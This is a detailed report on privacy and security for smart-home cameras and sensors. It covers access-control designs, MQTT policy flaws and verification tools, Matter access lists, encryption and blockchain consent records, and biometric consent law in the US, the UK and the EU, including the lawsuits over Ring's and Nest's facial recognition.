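A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that other software on the machine, including its operating system, should not be able to read. A training server can use one to combine the devices' updates. Before sending anything, each device asks the processor for a signed statement identifying the program running inside. If the program is the expected one, the device encrypts its update so that only the isolated part can decrypt it. The program can then compute scores for individual devices, add noise and release only the finished model.

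This makes trusted hardware more flexible than secure aggregation. Zaman and colleagues group it with methods that compute on encrypted data and warn that these can be too slow for small devices. Trusted hardware usually needs far less computation than the others, because the processor works on ordinary decrypted numbers inside the isolated area.

Users have to trust the chip's maker and the program. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such environments by measuring their timing, memory use or power consumption. The signed statement helps only if independent experts can inspect the program it identifies, because a program that secretly copied every update could also have a valid signature.

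### Recordings and templates left in storage

All these methods protect data during model training, but a product that uses them can still store its recordings carelessly. A camera could mask and add noise to the model updates it sends its maker, yet upload every clip to the same company without end-to-end encryption.

Federated learning does not remove the need to store templates, either. In Ding and colleagues' finished system, each device holds about 35 MB of templates, covering everyone it is supposed to recognise. A thief could therefore obtain the templates of thousands of people from one device unless the maker had also used template protection.

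When an owner erases a clip, the shared model keeps whatever it learned from it. The FTC ordered Ring to delete models as well as videos. With secure aggregation, however, a company cannot tell which part of a model came from which household, so honouring one family's deletion request could mean going back to a version from before the family joined and retraining without its data.

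## Access control for devices, households and clouds

Recordings and biometric templates stored in a camera or data centre need rules about who may open them, and access control is the part of the system that applies those rules. In a home, it might control who may unlock the door or watch live video, while a manufacturer's cloud has to apply similar rules to millions of devices.

### Three ways to write a rule

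Suppose a household wants its cleaner to open the front door on Tuesdays but never to view the hall camera.

Under role-based access control, the system attaches permissions to roles and gives each person one or more roles. For example, a homeowner could create a "cleaner" role whose only permission is to open the front door. If the cleaner tries to view the camera, the system refuses because the role doesn't include that permission. Roles are easy to understand, but a basic role has no schedule, so if the cleaner comes on Tuesdays, the owner would have to switch the role on every Tuesday morning and off again later.

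Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request by checking facts about the person, the device, the action and the circumstances against a rule. For example, a rule could allow a request if the person is a cleaner, the device is the front door lock, the action is opening it and the day is Tuesday. This enforces the cleaner's schedule only if the facts are right. A lock whose clock is a day off would admit the cleaner on the wrong day.

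Under capability-based access control, the cleaner's phone holds a token that grants the permission. The token could be a digitally signed message that reads "the holder may open the front door on Tuesdays until 30 June". The lock checks the signature and the date without looking the cleaner up in a list or contacting the cloud, and the camera doesn't accept the token. But anyone who copies the token may be able to use it, and the owner can't easily cancel it before it expires if the lock is offline.

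Real products often combine these methods. For example, AWS lets device makers write rules based on a device's type or other details in a registry.

### A least-privilege policy for the cloud

Least privilege means giving each person or device only the permissions it needs. For a robot vacuum with the serial number 1001, a least-privilege policy on the maker's message broker could read:

1. This credential may connect only under the name 1001, and only if the maker's registry assigns the credential to that vacuum.
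2. It may publish only to "vacuum/1001/status".
3. It may subscribe only to "vacuum/1001/command", and receive messages only from that topic.
4. The broker refuses everything else.

AWS's *Publish/Subscribe policy examples* includes a policy with this structure. The maker can use one policy for every vacuum, because the broker fills in the registered name when a vacuum connects. Someone who extracted the credential from vacuum 1001 would get these answers:

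| Request | Broker's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connect as vacuum 1001 | Allows it | The credential belongs to 1001 |
| Connect as vacuum 1002 | Refuses | The registry assigns the credential to 1001 |
| Subscribe to "vacuum/1002/status" | Refuses | The topic carries another vacuum's number |
| Subscribe to the status of all vacuums | Refuses | No rule allows it |
| Publish to "vacuum/1002/command" | Refuses | The topic carries another vacuum's number |
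| Publish to "vacuum/1001/command" | Refuses | Vacuums receive commands but don't send them |

The owner's phone needs the opposite permissions, which let it read the vacuum's status and send it commands. The cloud should grant them only while its records link that owner's account to vacuum 1001. If the link remains after the owner sells the vacuum, the previous owner can still see where it is cleaning.

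The policy covers only messages that pass through the broker. Manufacturers usually keep video clips and photographs in separate storage, and that storage needs its own check that the person requesting a file owns the device that recorded it.

### How a careful-looking policy fails

Many of these brokers use MQTT, a protocol in which each client chooses the ID it connects with. A maker might write that ID into the policy in place of the registered name, so that a client may subscribe to "vacuum/[client ID]/command". But MQTT treats a plus sign in a subscription as a wildcard for one level of a topic. An attacker with any valid credential could then connect with the ID "+" and subscribe to "vacuum/+/command", which covers every vacuum.

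AWS warns device makers about this trick and tells them to restrict which IDs can connect. The registered name is safer because the broker looks it up from the device's certificate, which an attacker can't choose.

These details are easy to get wrong. In one of AWS's own examples, for devices outside the registry, the text describes a policy based on the client ID, but the code uses the registered name, which such devices don't have. The mistake would probably lock devices out rather than expose them, but manufacturers copy examples like these into their products.

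Rules that list forbidden topics are harder to get right than rules that list permitted ones. *P-Verifier* (Jin, Xing and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical app, Hippokura, whose policy banned subscriptions to "xmd/session/#" to keep users out of each other's sessions. The # sign covers everything below that level. But a user could still subscribe to "xmd/#", which includes the same sessions, and in the researchers' test this exposed doctors' conversations and patients' personal details. Banning "xmd/#" as well would still have left "#", which covers every topic.

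Jin and colleagues examined 36 device makers that used AWS and confirmed 17 policy flaws at 13 of them, affecting at least 3.3 million users. The flaws let any user of one company's smart grills control all of them, and let any user of the health-monitoring company Biobeat collect other users' blood pressure, height and weight. The makers had fixed the flaws or were working on them when the paper appeared. The researchers also found flaws in 172 of 310 open-source projects (55%), though hobby projects probably get less checking than commercial products.

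### Testing a policy before release

Ordinary product testing can miss these faults because a vacuum with too many permissions still works normally. The maker needs to test requests that should fail. An engineer could register two vacuums to separate accounts, log in with the first vacuum's credential, and try to read the second vacuum's messages and send it commands. The engineer should then repeat the test with wildcards as topics and as client IDs. Any request that succeeds is a reason to delay the release. The test takes perhaps an afternoon and would have exposed the Shark fault.

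Software can also inspect the policies. AWS's *Permissions and policies* describes a pre-release test that checks whether the policies attached to a device's certificate contain wildcards. AWS also audits policies already in use. According to its *Amazon IoT policies overly permissive*, the audit gives its highest severity rating, "critical", to a policy that lets a device reach the data of a broad set of other devices. A separate check, rated "medium", looks for bans that may fail because the policy treats a wildcard as an ordinary character.

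P-Verifier, built by Jin and colleagues, translates a policy into logical formulas and searches for a request that the policy should refuse but would allow. It made no errors on 403 flawed and 303 secure policies. The researchers assembled this test set themselves, so the tool might do less well on mistakes they had not thought of.

Checking policies one at a time can miss information that passes through several devices. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) presents IoT:Poker, a tool that maps every route the policies permit. It was tested on an invented two-storey office building with 17 devices and cloud services. When a door on the first floor unlocks, it switches on a presence sensor, which sends a message to a nearby light bulb when somebody walks in. The tool found that a hijacked bulb on the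 second floor could connect under the ID "#" and read the same message, which reveals that someone has come through the door downstairs.

The researchers also ran IoT:Poker on 258 policies from real products, and it mapped them all in less than 64 seconds on a desktop computer. This speed test assigned the policies at random to imaginary devices, so it doesn't show how often real buildings leak information this way.

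### What people in a household want to allow

A correct cloud policy keeps strangers out of a family's devices, but the family still has to decide what its own members and visitors may do with them. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla et al., 2018) surveyed 425 people in the US about which functions of home devices they would let a spouse, teenager, child, visiting relative, babysitter or neighbour use.

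Participants' answers differed sharply depending on the device function as well as on who would have access. They generally trusted a spouse with almost everything and a neighbour with very little. I-Connect007 reports that teenagers, children, visiting relatives and babysitters each needed different permissions. Many products at the time offered only administrator and guest accounts, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *More rules for the intelligent household*. He and colleagues therefore recommend setting permissions for each function rather than for each device. A parent could then let a babysitter answer the doorbell without letting them view last month's clips.

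Six sets of default permissions would save owners a lot of work, but the survey covered only what people would allow others to do, not what babysitters or teenagers wanted the owner to see. The answers were also hypothetical, and people may set fewer restrictions in practice. When seven Seattle-area households used a prototype access-control app for a month, some relied largely on trust and existing house rules.

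Another approach gives a household member access immediately and notifies the others, who can object afterwards. In surveys of 604 people, some preferred this to ordinary permissions, depending on the device and the household. This is reasonable for sharing a thermostat, but someone who opens a bedroom camera will have seen the picture before anyone can object. The notifications can also reveal what people are doing.

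Revoking access to a device can be harder than granting it, especially when the device works with several companies' apps. Dark Reading describes an investigation of ten clouds, including Google Home, SmartThings and Philips Hue, which found that a user could keep control of a device after the owner had revoked their access. For example, an Airbnb guest might still be able to open the door after checking out. *Codema Attack* reports a related problem in 14 popular devices, where permissions were generally not coordinated across separate control channels. An owner who removes somebody in the maker's app may therefore have to check that person's access in Apple's or Google's app too.

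### When the administrator is the threat

If an abusive partner set up the cameras, he is usually the administrator, and the system is working as designed when it lets him watch the living room or remove his partner's account.

For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Diana Freed and colleagues interviewed 89 people, including survivors of abuse and professionals who support them. Many of the attacks interviewees described took no technical skill, because the abuser already had access and used the ordinary buttons and menus. The study covered phones and online accounts as well as home devices, so it doesn't show how common abuse through cameras is.

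People can also keep access to a home's devices after a relationship ends. In 2018 an English court jailed Ross Cairns for 11 months after he listened to his estranged wife through a wall-mounted tablet that controlled the home's heating, lights and alarm. He could still log in after moving out.

Better encryption wouldn't have helped, because an authorised phone holds the keys. Two-factor login wouldn't stop an administrator who has the second factor. If the couple share one username and password, nobody can tell from the access log which of them watched a clip.

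Makers could give two adults equal control, so neither can remove the other or delete the record of who viewed what. A light that comes on whenever somebody watches remotely would alert people who have no account. A reset button on the device lets a person who stays in the home cut off someone who has left. But an abuser who still lives there can also use it to lock out the victim, and an abuser who suddenly loses access may infer that the victim is planning to leave. Support services therefore often advise making a safety plan before changing any settings.

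### Matter's access control lists

Matter is a smart-home standard that lets one company's devices work with another company's apps. It places some access decisions in the device. Each Matter device stores an access control list, whose entries identify one or more controllers (such as a phone, tablet or home hub), the parts of the device they may use and one of these main privilege levels:

| Privilege | What it lets a controller do |
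|---|---|
| View | Read information, such as whether a door is locked |
| Operate | Also use the device's main functions |
| Manage | Also change lasting settings |
| Administer | Also edit the access control list |

A Matter device refuses any request that no entry in its access control list allows. For example, a lock's list could let a tablet in the hall operate the lock, while the camera's list omits the tablet. If a cleaner tries to view the camera's picture on that tablet, the camera refuses the request. Some Matter locks can also limit a PIN to certain days of the week, so a cleaner's PIN could work only on Tuesdays.

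However, the list identifies controllers, not the people using them. If the tablet has permission to view the camera feed, the camera cannot distinguish the owner from a cleaner using the same tablet. The app has to check who is using it, and the camera will accept any request the app wrongly allows.

An owner can connect a device to several platforms, each with its own administrator. Matter 1.6, published in June 2026, adds an option, Joint Fabric, that lets platforms share the management of devices. *Matter 1.6* describes it as a way to remove some limitations of the earlier arrangement. Shared management could make it easier to remove a former partner's access on every platform at once, but it could also spread one platform's mistake to the others.

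Matter 1.5, which the Matter Handbook dates to November 2025, added support for cameras, including live video and two-way audio (Connectivity Standards Alliance, *Matter 1.5 Introduces Cameras, Closures, and Enhanced Energy Management Capabilities*). Products are only now starting to adopt it. Ben (2026), in *Matter für Nest-Kameras*, reported in August that three current Google Nest cameras and a floodlight bundle had been certified for version 1.5.1, which suggested that Google was preparing to open them to other platforms. The open-source program Home Assistant needed a new Matter component to support cameras in its November release, according to Schock (2026), in *Matter Server 9.3*.

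Matter cameras send live video with WebRTC, a technology commonly used for video calls, which encrypts the stream between the camera and the receiver. If the receiver is the owner's phone, nobody in between can watch. If the receiver is a platform's server, that server can decrypt the video, and the camera's access control list has no effect on what happens to the video there.

The access control lists may soon have to protect other sensor data as well as video, because Matter 1.6 includes a provisional feature called Ambient Sensing. Montenegro, Son and colleagues, in *CSA Matter 1.6 Release*, describe it as a source of information about what is going on in the home. A thermostat that only needs data on whether a room is occupied shouldn't automatically get access to everything else the sensors detect.

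### Encryption that enforces the rules

With end-to-end encryption, a mistaken cloud permission exposes much less, because the cloud can't read the video. To let several people watch, the camera can encrypt each clip's key separately for every authorised phone. In *Home Accessories*, Apple promises end-to-end encryption in Apple Home for data from a forthcoming range that includes cameras and a door lock.

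If a camera accepts commands from the cloud, an intruder who controls the message broker could get around the video encryption by adding another phone. The camera would then encrypt new clips for that phone as well. To prevent this, the camera should accept a new phone only if an already authorized phone has signed the request. Removing a phone protects later clips, but not those the phone has already downloaded.

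In *Building a Privacy-Preserving Smart Camera System* (2022), Yohan Beugin and colleagues tested whether inexpensive hardware could do all this while still letting users share and delete clips. Their system, CaCTUs, streamed live video at 480p and ten frames a second, with a delay of about two seconds. That is good enough to see who is at the door, though commercial cameras offer much sharper and smoother video.

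Attribute-based encryption builds the access rule into the encryption. A camera might encrypt a clip under the rule "resident, or neighbour with porch access". An authority gives each person a key that contains their attributes, and the key decrypts the clip only if those attributes satisfy the rule. A neighbour without porch access and a courier with it can't combine their keys to open the clip. To save time, the camera encrypts the video with ordinary symmetric encryption and uses the slower attribute-based method only to encrypt the short key that unlocks the video.

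Attribute-based encryption would suit a block of flats, where listing every authorised phone for every clip would be tedious. But whoever issues the keys can also make one that opens everything, so a manufacturer in that role could still watch the clips. Cancelling a permission is also difficult, because a former neighbour's key keeps working on old clips and on any new ones with the same access rule. In *On the Feasibility of Attribute-Based Encryption on Internet of Things Devices* (2016), Moreno Ambrosin and colleagues tested the method on four small computers and concluded that it was practical on them.

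### Consent records on a blockchain

Some researchers propose recording permissions on a blockchain, a ledger that several computers copy and extend together. Each block of entries contains a hash of the previous block. Altering an old entry changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block, so the other computers can detect the change. A device maker therefore could not secretly rewrite the record to claim that a customer had agreed to share a clip.

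*A Survey on Privacy Preservation Techniques in IoT Systems* describes a typical design in which the data stays encrypted in ordinary storage and the ledger holds only the access rules and a hash of the data. A smart contract, which is a program on the ledger, checks each request against those rules. The survey warns that delay and computing load can be bottlenecks, and that many of the privacy techniques it reviews remain theoretical.

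The ledger also records only the requests that go through it. If an employee with the decryption key copies a clip directly from storage, the ledger won't show it. *Blockchain for IoT Security and Privacy* (2017), an early and influential proposal by Ali Dorri and colleagues, applied the idea to a smart home, using a private ledger run by a computer in the house.

| Proposal | What the researchers tested | Hardware | What they measured |
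|---|---|---|---|
| CaCTUs | Working camera system with a phone app | Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer | Delay, frame rate and resolution |
| Attribute-based encryption | Encryption and decryption | Two Intel boards and two Raspberry Pi models | Computing costs, such as time and energy |
| Smart-home blockchain | Simulated sensors sending data to a home ledger | None; a simulator imitated small sensors | Traffic, processing time and energy |

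These results show how much the protection would slow the systems and how much extra energy it would use. They don't measure leakage, such as how many recordings an intruder or a dishonest employee could still open. The designers based their security claims on the properties of the encryption or ledger. Such reasoning can be sound, but the Hippokura policy also looked secure until someone tried to bypass it.

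An immutable ledger is especially hard to reconcile with a right to deletion. Suppose a cleaner asks a household to erase all records about her, and the ledger contains an entry allowing her to open the door on Tuesdays. Removing the entry would break the chain of hashes, and the owner of every computer with a copy would have to agree to rebuild it. If the owners are different companies, one may refuse or no longer exist.

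Storing only a hash of the entry doesn't necessarily solve this. If a record consists of a name and the minute at which the door opened, someone with a list of 50 possible names could hash every combination for a whole year and look for a match, which would reveal who came in and when. An ordinary laptop could hash all of these roughly 26 million guesses (50 × 525,600) in well under a minute.

A better design adds a long random number to each record before hashing it and keeps both the number and the record off the ledger. Once both are deleted, nobody can link the remaining hash to the cleaner by guessing. But any account numbers or access rules stored in readable form on the ledger will remain. The European Data Protection Board advised in 2025 that organisations should generally avoid putting personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles. For most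 households, a signed log that the owner can download would prevent the maker from changing past entries unnoticed and would be much easier to erase.

### Separating devices on the home network

Owners can put connected devices on a separate network from their phones and laptops without waiting for manufacturers to act. Many routers offer a guest network that can be used for this. If an intruder takes over a vacuum on the guest network, the router should block it from reaching a laptop on the main network. Separation also limits the damage if someone steals a Wi-Fi password stored on a device, like those on the Shark vacuums, because the password gives access only to the devices' network.

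Devices on the guest network may still be able to attack one another. A hijacked vacuum could exploit the Tapo camera's login flaw if both were on that network, unless the router also blocks traffic between guest devices. Blocking this traffic is safer, but it can stop a speaker from detecting a television or a phone from controlling a light directly.

A router can also restrict which internet addresses a device contacts. *Blocking Without Breaking* (Anna Maria Mandalari and colleagues, 2021) tested 31 devices and found that 16 contacted at least one destination they didn't need for their main functions. Blocking those destinations reduces the number of companies that receive data, but devices often can't work without their maker's own servers.

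Tam et al. (2022) suggest controlling when devices may communicate. They point out that a doorbell could upload sound or video while nobody is using its app, and a motion sensor could report movement when the alarm is off. A router that could detect whether the app was open or the alarm was set could block such traffic at other times. This would work best for live streams, because a device with enough storage could save its recordings and upload them once the router allowed traffic again. Blocking all of a doorbell's traffic until the owner opens the app would also prevent it from alerting the owner to a visitor.

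A home network cannot control who opens a recording once it has reached the manufacturer's cloud. Putting a DJI Romo on its own network would not have stopped another customer's token from working, because DJI's servers supplied the data.

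## Whose consent the law requires for recording a face or voice

Consent law applies when a company first computes a template from somebody's face or voice, while access control limits who can open a recording or template that already exists. An owner who turns on face recognition has at least accepted the maker's terms, but a courier who comes to the door has not agreed to anything.

### Ring's Familiar Faces

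Ring introduced Familiar Faces, an optional feature that lets owners name up to 50 visitors, in the US in December 2025 and in the UK in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* reports EFF's warning that the software must scan everyone who approaches the camera to check whether they match a saved face. That includes postal workers, canvassers, children and people walking past.

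According to its support pages, Ring deletes an unnamed profile from its cloud after 30 days without recognition, and any profile after 180 days. Amazon previously said that named faces stay until the owner deletes them, so the practice may have changed.

Both periods start again each time the camera recognises the person. Someone who walks onto a porch once should disappear from the system after 30 days, but a courier who visits every week would never reach that limit. People whose work takes them to the same doors are therefore the most likely to stay in the database.

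Ring does not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of their biometric privacy laws. Portland's ordinance, in force since 2021, bans private organisations from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops. The ban does not obviously cover a doorbell on a private house, so Ring may be reading the ordinance cautiously or preventing business customers there from using the feature.

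Elsewhere, Ring leaves it to the owner to get consent. Its UK announcement mentions prompts that tell owners to get visitors' explicit consent where the law requires it. EFF argues that collecting biometric data in any state that requires opt-in consent carries "huge legal risk" for the company, because the person in the picture is usually not the one who opted in.

### What the Ring plaintiffs allege

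Charles Sigwalt of Virginia sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Seattle on 1 June 2026. In Hecht Partners' *Class Action Complaint* (2026), he alleges that Ring cameras collected his face data without his knowledge when he visited friends and relatives, and he believes Ring still has his template. He wants to represent everyone in the US whose face data the feature has collected, with a separate group for Virginia.

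The figure of at least $5 million in damages that press reports often mention is the minimum for bringing this kind of class action in federal court, and is a poor guide to what the case is worth. Sigwalt's lawyers value each person's face data at $20 to $134, but they take that range from companies' blog posts about savings and fraud prevention, which are weak evidence of what a passer-by has lost.

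Sigwalt also disputes Ring's deletion periods. He points out that an owner can cancel a subscription, resubscribe and find the saved profiles still working. That would contradict Ring's policy only if more than 180 days passed between cancelling and resubscribing, and he doesn't specify the interval in the complaint.

His lawyers also cite a 2019 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 46% of respondents wanted to be able to opt out of face recognition. The respondents were British adults and the survey was not about doorbells, so it is only indirect evidence of what Americans expect on a friend's porch.

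The original complaint relies on general laws, because neither Virginia nor the US as a whole has a statute that lets individuals sue over face templates. Its claims include:

- unfair or deceptive business practices under Virginia consumer law
- commercial use of a person's picture without written consent
- examining identifying information by computer without authority
- intrusion upon seclusion, the common-law wrong of deliberately prying into somebody's private affairs in a highly offensive way

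The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint a week later, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs file amended US privacy claims over Amazon Ring* (2026). Hagens Berman, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, now lists the case as Ortega v. Amazon, under the same case number, on its page *Amazon.com Ring Camera Data Privacy Class Action*.

### Amazon's motion to dismiss

Amazon declined to comment when the suit began, according to *Amazon's Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald. In September, Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Kimery (2026), in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, Amazon argues that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that they cannot use broad state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise. As of late September, Judge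 Kymberly Evanson had not ruled on either argument.

The first argument points to a practical difficulty for any bystander, because the lack of notice that Sigwalt complains about also makes his case hard to prove. He could ask his friends to check their settings and face libraries. A picture of him still stored there would be much better evidence than a general belief that Ring must have scanned him.

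Courts can dismiss a privacy suit if the plaintiffs don't allege a specific injury. A federal judge in California did so in July 2026 in a case about Google's Gemini assistant, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again, according to Mealey's *AI Privacy Suit Against Google Dismissed For Lack Of Alleged Specific Harm* (2026). Suits over face templates may be harder to dismiss on this ground. In Patel v. Facebook (2019), the federal appeals court that covers both Washington and California held that creating a face template without consent invades a person's private affairs, which was enough of an injury to sue over. But those plaintiffs sued under an Illinois statute, and Facebook did not dispute that it ran face recognition on its users' photos.

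The same problem could return if the case succeeds. Sigwalt's lawyers say the class members can be identified from Ring's records, but many of the templates in those records have no name attached, and an owner's label might be "Dad" or "the postman". To find out who is entitled to money, Ring might have to ask claimants for a photograph and search its templates for a match, which is the sort of search the plaintiffs object to.

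Amazon's second argument is stronger in Virginia than it first appears. The state's Consumer Data Protection Act requires consent to process sensitive data, including biometric data, but only the attorney general can enforce it. The act's definition of biometric data also excludes video recordings and "data generated therefrom", which could include a template computed from doorbell video. If so, Sigwalt would be asking the court to find that a general consumer law provides a protection that the state's privacy law does not.

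The plaintiffs can reply that intrusion upon seclusion is much older than any biometric statute, and that courts have often applied it to new technology. But it is harder to claim seclusion on a porch, because people who walk up to a front door expect the household to see them and probably expect to be filmed. The Seattle court could be the first to decide whether they also expect a company to measure their face and recognise them on their next visit.

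### The suits over Google's Nest cameras

Google has faced at least four similar suits over Familiar Face Detection, the equivalent feature on its Nest cameras. All four are in the federal court for Northern California.

| Case | Filed in 2026 | Position in early October |
|---|---|---|
| Fennessy v. Google | 29 June | Combined as In re Nest Privacy Litigation |
| Trevino v. Google | 1 July | Combined as In re Nest Privacy Litigation |
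| Morgan v. Google | 9 July | Not among the three combined cases |
| Miller v. Google | 17 July | Combined as In re Nest Privacy Litigation |

Levine (2026) reports in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* that Judge Edward Davila combined the three cases on 4 September and that the plaintiffs had until 19 October to file a single amended complaint. At the start of October, no court had found Google liable or approved a class.

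The plaintiff in Miller, a Californian, says Nest cameras scanned her as she walked through neighbourhoods and visited homes. She alleges that Google stores faces whether or not they match anyone, has no way to exclude children and does not disclose how long it keeps unfamiliar faces. The Morgan plaintiffs bring eight claims, including one under California's right of publicity, according to law firm Baird Holm's note *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026).

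Google tells owners to check local privacy laws and, if required, get a person's permission before saving their face data. The word "before" is slightly misleading, because the camera has to detect and analyse a face before the owner can choose whether to save it.

Newer Nest cameras store face templates in their own memory, so Google could argue that it never collected them. Ring can't make that argument because it runs face recognition on its own servers.

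### Illinois: written consent and private lawsuits

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, iris and retina scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. A private organisation must do three things before it collects any of these:

1. Tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data.
2. Tell them in writing why, and for how long.
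3. Get a written release from them.

Illinois law also requires a company to publish a schedule for deleting biometric data and bars it from selling the data. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are higher. The state supreme court ruled in Rosenbach v. Six Flags (2019) that they do not have to show harm beyond the violation itself. The case concerned a 14-year-old whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken for a season pass.

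In 2023 the same court decided, in Cothron v. White Castle, that a company breaks the law each time it scans somebody without the required consent, not only the first time. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose staff used fingerprints to open their payslips, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In response, the legislature amended the law in August 2024. A person can now recover damages only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data by the same method, and an electronic signature counts as a written release.

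Suppose a doorbell company negligently scans a courier on 200 visits in a year. Under the 2023 ruling, the courier could have claimed $1,000 for each visit, or $200,000. The amendment removed the most extreme totals by limiting the courier's claim to $1,000, but a company that scanned 500,000 people would still face claims of $500 million.

BIPA protects people who are not customers, though the extent of that protection is uncertain. In Zellmer v. Meta (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because the company had analysed his face in photographs that his friends uploaded. The appeals court rejected the idea that the law covers only users. He still lost, because Facebook's software made only a temporary "face signature" of a non-user, and the court accepted evidence that this could not identify him.

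The result might be different for Ring's system than for Facebook's, because Ring's keeps an unnamed profile for at least 30 days so that it can recognise the person again. The law is unsettled on whether recognising an unnamed visitor counts as identifying them. A company would have a better defence if its camera compared each face with the household's templates and discarded strangers' data at once.

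Two cases against Apple address whether biometric data stored on a user's phone or in the cloud counts as Apple's. In Barnett v. Apple (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not possess or collect the face and fingerprint data used to unlock its phones, because the data stayed on each user's phone under the user's control. A more recent case concerns the 128-number templates that Apple's Photos app computes from pictures. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* that a judge ruled on 30 September that encrypted data in the cloud still counts as Apple's under BIPA. The judge also withdrew approval from one of the three classes of plaintiffs, and the remaining claims have yet to be decided.

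If higher courts agree, encrypting templates will protect them from intruders, but the company will still have to ask for consent. Keeping the templates on the device might both protect them and remove the duty to ask.

A specific statute makes a large difference to how a case starts. In 2022, the Seattle court now hearing the Ring case refused to dismiss a BIPA suit against Amazon and described the company as "rehashing its failed arguments", according to IAPP's *BIPA suits move forward against Amazon, Clearview AI* (2022). The Ring plaintiffs cannot use that law unless Familiar Faces scanned them in Illinois. An Illinois resident visiting a friend in Indiana loses most of its protection.

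### Texas: consent enforced by the state

Texas has had a biometric law since 2009. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Texas AG Sues Google for Alleged Violations of State Biometric Privacy Law* (2022) explains that a company may not collect biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose unless it informs the person and gets their consent. The consent does not have to be in writing. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, but only the attorney general can seek them, so a courier who objects to being recorded by a doorbell camera can only complain to the state.

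Texas brought no case under the law for 13 years, then sued Meta in February 2022 and Google that October. The Google suit alleged that the company had collected millions of Texans' voiceprints and face records since 2015 through products including Google Photos, Google Assistant and the Nest Hub Max display. Tech Newsday's *Texas AG sues Google for alleged violation of state consumer protection law* (2022) adds that the suit also covered the Nest camera that films people approaching a front door.

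Google replied that the state was "mischaracterizing our products". In a statement quoted in The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Google for compiling Texans’ biometric data* (2022), it described face and voice matching on the Nest Hub Max as off by default and optional for users. Amazon makes the same point about Familiar Faces. This is a good response to a customer who claims to have been tricked, but it doesn't address the consent of guests, who don't choose the device's settings.

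Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024 and Google for $1.375 billion in 2025, though the Google settlement also covered location tracking and private browsing. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. Because both cases settled, no Texas court decided whether an owner's choice to switch on face recognition can count as consent for everyone else.

Under an amendment that took effect in January 2026, a company can no longer treat a picture on the internet as consent to collect facial data from it, unless the person in the picture made it public. That would help people whose friends post photos of them, but the amendment does not mention doorbells.

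### When a voice recording becomes a voiceprint

BIPA and the Texas law both cover voiceprints but not ordinary sound recordings. They may therefore not cover a smart speaker's recording of a guest's question until software uses it to recognise the guest. It can be hard to tell whether a company has collected a voiceprint. In June 2026, a federal judge in California let an Illinois woman continue a proposed class action against Meta because the parties still disputed whether the company had obtained her voice in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

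Older eavesdropping laws govern recording conversations. US federal law generally allows someone to record a private conversation if one participant consents. About a dozen states, including California and Washington, require every participant to consent.

If a doorbell records two visitors talking to each other while they wait, the recording lacks consent under either rule, because the owner is not part of the conversation and neither visitor has agreed to be recorded. The visitors would still have to show that they reasonably expected privacy, which is difficult on a doorstep with a visible camera and easier in a living room with a speaker on the shelf.

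### The GDPR and the household exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has stricter rules for face templates than for ordinary video. Someone who films a visitor can often rely on a "legitimate interest", such as preventing burglary, if the visitor's rights do not outweigh it. Article 9 bans processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not on the list. For a doorbell that names visitors, the only realistic exception is the visitor's explicit consent.

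Consent has to be informed, specific and freely given. A visitor would not give such consent by walking past a sign on a gate, and the owner's agreement on the visitor's behalf would not count either.

The GDPR does not apply to people acting in the course of a "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping a family album on a laptop. In 2014, the EU's highest court considered home cameras in the case of František Ryneš, a Czech man who had installed a camera on his house after someone repeatedly broke his windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the front door of the house opposite. The footage led police to two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording.

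The court ruled that using a camera that covers even part of a public space is not a purely personal or household activity. The ruling interpreted an earlier directive, but the GDPR keeps the same wording. The judges also said that Ryneš's interest in protecting his family and property could count in his favour, so the ruling brought him under the rules but did not ban his camera.

The household exemption covers only the owner. Under the GDPR's introductory text, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. The owner of a camera that records only the hallway might be exempt, but the maker would still need a lawful basis to compute face templates on its servers.

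British law has kept these rules since Brexit. In 2021, a county court judge in Oxford ruled for Mary Fairhurst, whose neighbour had installed a Ring doorbell and other cameras. The judge accepted that the doorbell's brief pictures of her passing could be justified, but found its sound recording excessive because the microphone picked up conversations well beyond the area the camera covered. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it predates Familiar Faces by several years. An owner who now turns that feature on would also have to comply with the stricter rule on biometric data.

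Enforcement is strong on paper but weaker in practice. People can complain to a regulator without paying a lawyer or go to court for compensation, and regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But regulators rarely spend much time on one doorbell, and Fairhurst had to sue her neighbour herself.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems and includes some rules specifically for biometrics. Several bans have applied since February 2025. One prohibits building or expanding face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV footage. A company that turned its customers' camera archives into a general face database could violate this ban. Another restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding abduction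 victims.

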